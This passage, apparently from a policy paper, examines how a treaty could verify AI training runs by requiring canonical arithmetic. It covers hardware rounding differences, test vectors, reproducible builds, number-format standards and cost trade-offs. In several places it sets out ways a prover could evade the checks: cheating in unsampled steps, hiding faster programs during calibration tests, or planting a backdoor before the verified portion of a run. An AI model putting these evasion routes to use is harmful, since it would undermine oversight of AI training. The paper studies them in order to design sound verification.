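Treaty drafters could not simply refer to IEEE 754 for the rounding. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) finds that NVIDIA's matrix units follow none of the standard's rounding modes. For example, the exact sum of 1 and −2⁻³⁰ is slightly less than 1, so rounding toward zero in FP32 would give 1 − 2⁻²⁴, but a unit that drops the small term during alignment returns 1. Even one chip can follow more than one rounding rule. Yang and colleagues found that two matrix instructions on NVIDIA's GB300 gave identical bits with 16-bit inputs but not with 8-bit floating-point inputs.

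A mixed standard therefore looks most practical, with exact sums for matrix products and gradients and a fixed order for the smaller sums in normalization and the loss. The main drawback is that the time for exact sums depends on the data, as CertiSum's slower steps on program code showed, while a fixed order always takes the same number of additions.

### Testing whether software follows the rule

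The parties would need a reference implementation that anyone can read. It could be slow, since each side could write its own fast version and compare the results. A closed library such as RepOps could be one of the fast versions, but it could not define the correct answer.

P3109 offers a model for the definitions. Fitzgibbon and colleagues describe how the working group generates its text mechanically from formal specifications that define a result for every input. Others can check the specification independently. *FLoPS* (2026) restates it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and notes that developers of P3109 chips need a verified specification to test their circuits against.

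The treaty would next have to specify test vectors, which are inputs with known correct outputs. Random inputs are a weak test because most of them don't trigger the unusual cases. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* therefore uses inputs designed to expose one feature at a time and explains why each works. The *SMT Formalization* uses a solver to find inputs for which two candidate rounding rules give different results. Both methods could produce test vectors for a treaty.

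Tests can easily miss an error like the one found in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library. Yang and colleagues filled two matrices with ones, so every entry of the product should have equalled the number of terms in the sum. On a GB300, version 13.1.1 returned 8,640 for a sum of 8,648 terms because it left out the last eight. Version 12.8.5 got that sum right but lost eight terms from a sum of 57,608, which version 13.1 computed correctly. The defect affected 60 of the 110,813 matrix shapes in one test. A treaty would have to require tests of the shapes that the declared run uses, repeated after every library update.

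Even correct source code may not guarantee identical results, because the chipmaker's assembler or a driver update can still change the output bits. Yang and colleagues describe this as a known hazard but did not measure how often it happens. Their checker compares compiled kernels without running them. In tests on 51,152 kernel versions for NVIDIA's GB300 and 4,500 for an AMD GPU, it never classified two kernels as equivalent when their outputs differed.

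However, the checker reads the assembly code, and the assembler can still change the program after that. Checking the final machine code would be harder because NVIDIA doesn't document its format. The checker would also reject many kernels whose outputs match. It sorted 2,720 versions of an attention kernel into 2,655 groups, although their outputs fell into only 266.

The parties could fix the compiler and driver versions and distribute machine code identified by a hash. Software developers have a related practice called reproducible builds, which lets anyone rebuild the same program, bit for bit, from its published source. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, the operating-system projects Debian, Tails and NixOS have worked to make this possible. An independent rebuild can reveal that a compromised build server has altered a program. For a treaty, a matching rebuild would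 show that the machine code came from the agreed source and compiler, but not that the compiler was correct.

Exact summation reduces the risk, because regrouping additions that don't round cannot change the result. Under a fixed-order rule, the same regrouping can make an honest replay fail. Conversions to short formats remain vulnerable under either rule.

Replaying training steps would also test conformance throughout the run. The parties could start with the first few hundred steps, so the prover would not spend months running a program that would fail every later check.

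### Following new number formats

A fixed standard would soon fall behind the chips. Lemieux and Overton list the number formats NVIDIA has added to its matrix hardware: 16-bit floating point in 2017, 8-bit and 4-bit integers in 2018, BF16 and TF32 in 2020, 8-bit floating point in 2023, and 6-bit and 4-bit floating point in 2025. If the treaty named a format in its main text, the parties might have to renegotiate it every two or three years.

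A treaty that specified only "4-bit floating point with two exponent bits" would be ambiguous, because formats from two standards bodies share that layout but assign different values to some of the same bit patterns. The Open Compute Project, an industry group, agreed on its MX formats quickly and published them in 2023. Lemieux and Overton expect the slower IEEE process to standardize the P3109 formats in 2027. The bits 0111 stand for 6 in MXFP4 and for 3 in the corresponding P3109 format, and 1000 is negative zero in MXFP4 and NaN in P3109.

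P3109 could make updates easier. It defines a family of formats by four properties: the total number of bits, the precision, whether values can be negative and whether infinities exist. It defines each operation as converting the inputs to real numbers, applying the exact mathematical function, rounding the result and limiting it to the format's range. The parties could admit a new format by naming its four properties, and the definitions of its operations would follow from them.

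But a chip can offer P3109 arithmetic without always returning the defined result. A vendor may, for instance, supply operations that turn subnormals into zero. Fitzgibbon and colleagues describe κ-approximation, a measure vendors can use to state how accurate an approximate operation is. A treaty would have to require the exact versions. It would also need its own rules for sums across chips, the optimizer, the data and the hashes, because a standard for formats and operations doesn't cover them.

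A technical annex could list the permitted formats and methods, and each declaration could include a version number. A run would keep the version it started with, so an amendment could not make an old checkpoint unverifiable. Rhyner and colleagues expect CertiSum's approach to extend to MXFP6, which has the same kind of scales as MXFP4. They also expect it to extend to MXFP8, though the longer elements would make more outputs fail the quick checks.

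### Huawei's Ascend and Google's TPU

The evidence comes almost entirely from AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, but the parties may be unable to buy the same chips. Baker and colleagues note that the United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries. A verifier might therefore have to compare GPUs with Huawei's Ascend processors or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

No published study appears to have reconstructed how the Ascend matrix unit rounds, as researchers have done for AMD and NVIDIA. According to *ENEC* (2026), the Ascend 910B2 has 24 cores, each with one unit for matrix products and two vector units for other work, including reductions, so the parties would have to test both kinds of unit. *Ascend to Science* (2026), which uses three generations of the chip for scientific computing, reports that several of its results depend on the generation and the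 software. These differences aren't direct evidence about rounding, but they suggest that a test of one Ascend model shouldn't count for the others.

There is a little more evidence for TPUs. Zhuang and colleagues reported identical accuracy on repeated TPUv2 runs, which suggests that results on one kind of chip don't vary between runs but isn't evidence that they would match a GPU's. Google introduced BF16 with the same chip, but two chips that use BF16 may still handle its arithmetic differently. For example, Lemieux and Overton note that some BF16 hardware turns subnormals into zero.

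Both chips might still be able to follow an exact rule if their matrix units, or slower general-purpose units, can produce the required sums. Nobody has published how fast they would do so, and a state that depends on either chip would need to know that before agreeing to the rule.

### Who bears the cost

Any choice of arithmetic favours some chips. An int8 rule would suit NVIDIA's B200 and penalize the B300, which has little int8 capacity. A 4-bit rule would suit both, but NVIDIA's H100 has no 4-bit matrix unit. An H100 should be able to compute the same sums in its BF16 unit, but its owner would get the lower accuracy of 4-bit numbers without their speed.

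If one party's chips ran at the lower end of CertiSum's slowdown range and the other's at the upper end, the second party would need about 44% more chip time for the same 100-day run. Both ends of that range come from one model of AMD GPU running different language models, so the real gap between two makers' chips could be larger or smaller. Each party would have reason to propose the arithmetic that its own chips handle best.

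The parties could compensate for such a gap. If the treaty limits the number of training operations, it could count only those that the mathematical model requires and ignore the extra work of checking and recomputing sums. If it limits the number of chips, the party with less suitable hardware could receive a larger allowance. The parties would have to base that allowance on tests of both sides' chips, and a party might hide a faster program during the tests to get a larger allowance.

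In the longer run, chipmakers could build hardware for the rule. Lemieux and Overton report that, on a 7-nanometre manufacturing process, multiplying two 8-bit integers and adding the product to a 32-bit integer takes 100 femtojoules, while the same work with BF16 multiplication and FP32 addition takes 590. These figures leave out the logic that handles scale factors, but they suggest that exact sums don't have to take much energy on a chip designed for them. A party without its own chip industry would still depend on chipmakers' willingness to build such chips.

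### Whether the whole run has to follow the rule

A replay can match only if the prover computed that step under the canonical rule. The verifier chooses steps after the prover has committed to their hashes, so the prover has to follow the rule in every step that might be chosen. Announcing the choice in advance would save time but defeat the check, because a dishonest prover could cheat in all the other steps.

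The prover also can't train in fast arithmetic and later recompute the chosen steps in the canonical arithmetic. The recomputed results would differ from the originals in the last bits, so their hashes wouldn't match the committed ones, and the verifier would again have to decide how much difference to accept. Every operation within a step has to follow the rule too, because a single matrix product computed outside it is enough to change the final hash.

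With exact summation, the prover may use any fast method that returns the exact result, even if it does not follow the steps in the reference program.

A treaty could also apply the rule to only part of a run, such as training beyond a certain amount of computation. The parties would then know exactly how the later checkpoints followed from the first one covered. They would need another way to check how the prover had obtained that first checkpoint, because replaying the later training would not reveal a backdoor planted earlier.

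### When the trade is worth making

Whether canonical arithmetic or emulation is cheaper depends on how many steps the verifier samples. Suppose a run has N steps and the verifier replays k of them. If canonical training takes s times as long as ordinary training, and emulating a step takes e times as many resources as the original step, emulation is cheaper overall when

e < (s − 1) × N / k.

This ignores the small amount of compute needed to replay the sampled steps canonically. For 300 replays in a run with as many steps as Open-1B's, the limit is about 32 to 163 at CertiSum's slowdown and 1,130 to 1,570 at Open-1B's. Hawkeye's factor of 120,000 is far above both ranges, even though an M4 Pro costs much less than a data-center GPU. But with ten times as many steps and the same 300 replays, the limit would be ten times higher, so a much faster emulator could become the better choice for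 very long runs.

A party that values speed might lose no training time by using CertiSum if it now trains in BF16 and can accept 4-bit accuracy, but it might lose at least 12% if it already trains in a 4-bit format. At Open-1B's ratio, such a party would have good reason to refuse CertiSum and offer instead to train deterministically on its own chips and give the verifier samples or detailed descriptions.

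Speed relative to a rival matters as well. A rule that slows both parties equally gives neither an advantage over the other, though both fall behind states that haven't signed. A moderate slowdown is therefore easier to accept in an agreement that includes all the leading developers.

A party that values certainty might accept a slowdown of 60%, because exact matching leaves the prover no freedom to vary the last bits and lets the verifier use its own chips. That party has less reason to pay several times the usual cost while there are easier ways to cheat. If a rival could secretly train a model elsewhere, the verifier would gain more from a reliable register of chips than from a perfect replay of the declared run. Once the register is reliable, a false declaration becomes one of the main ways left to cheat, so exact matching is worth more.
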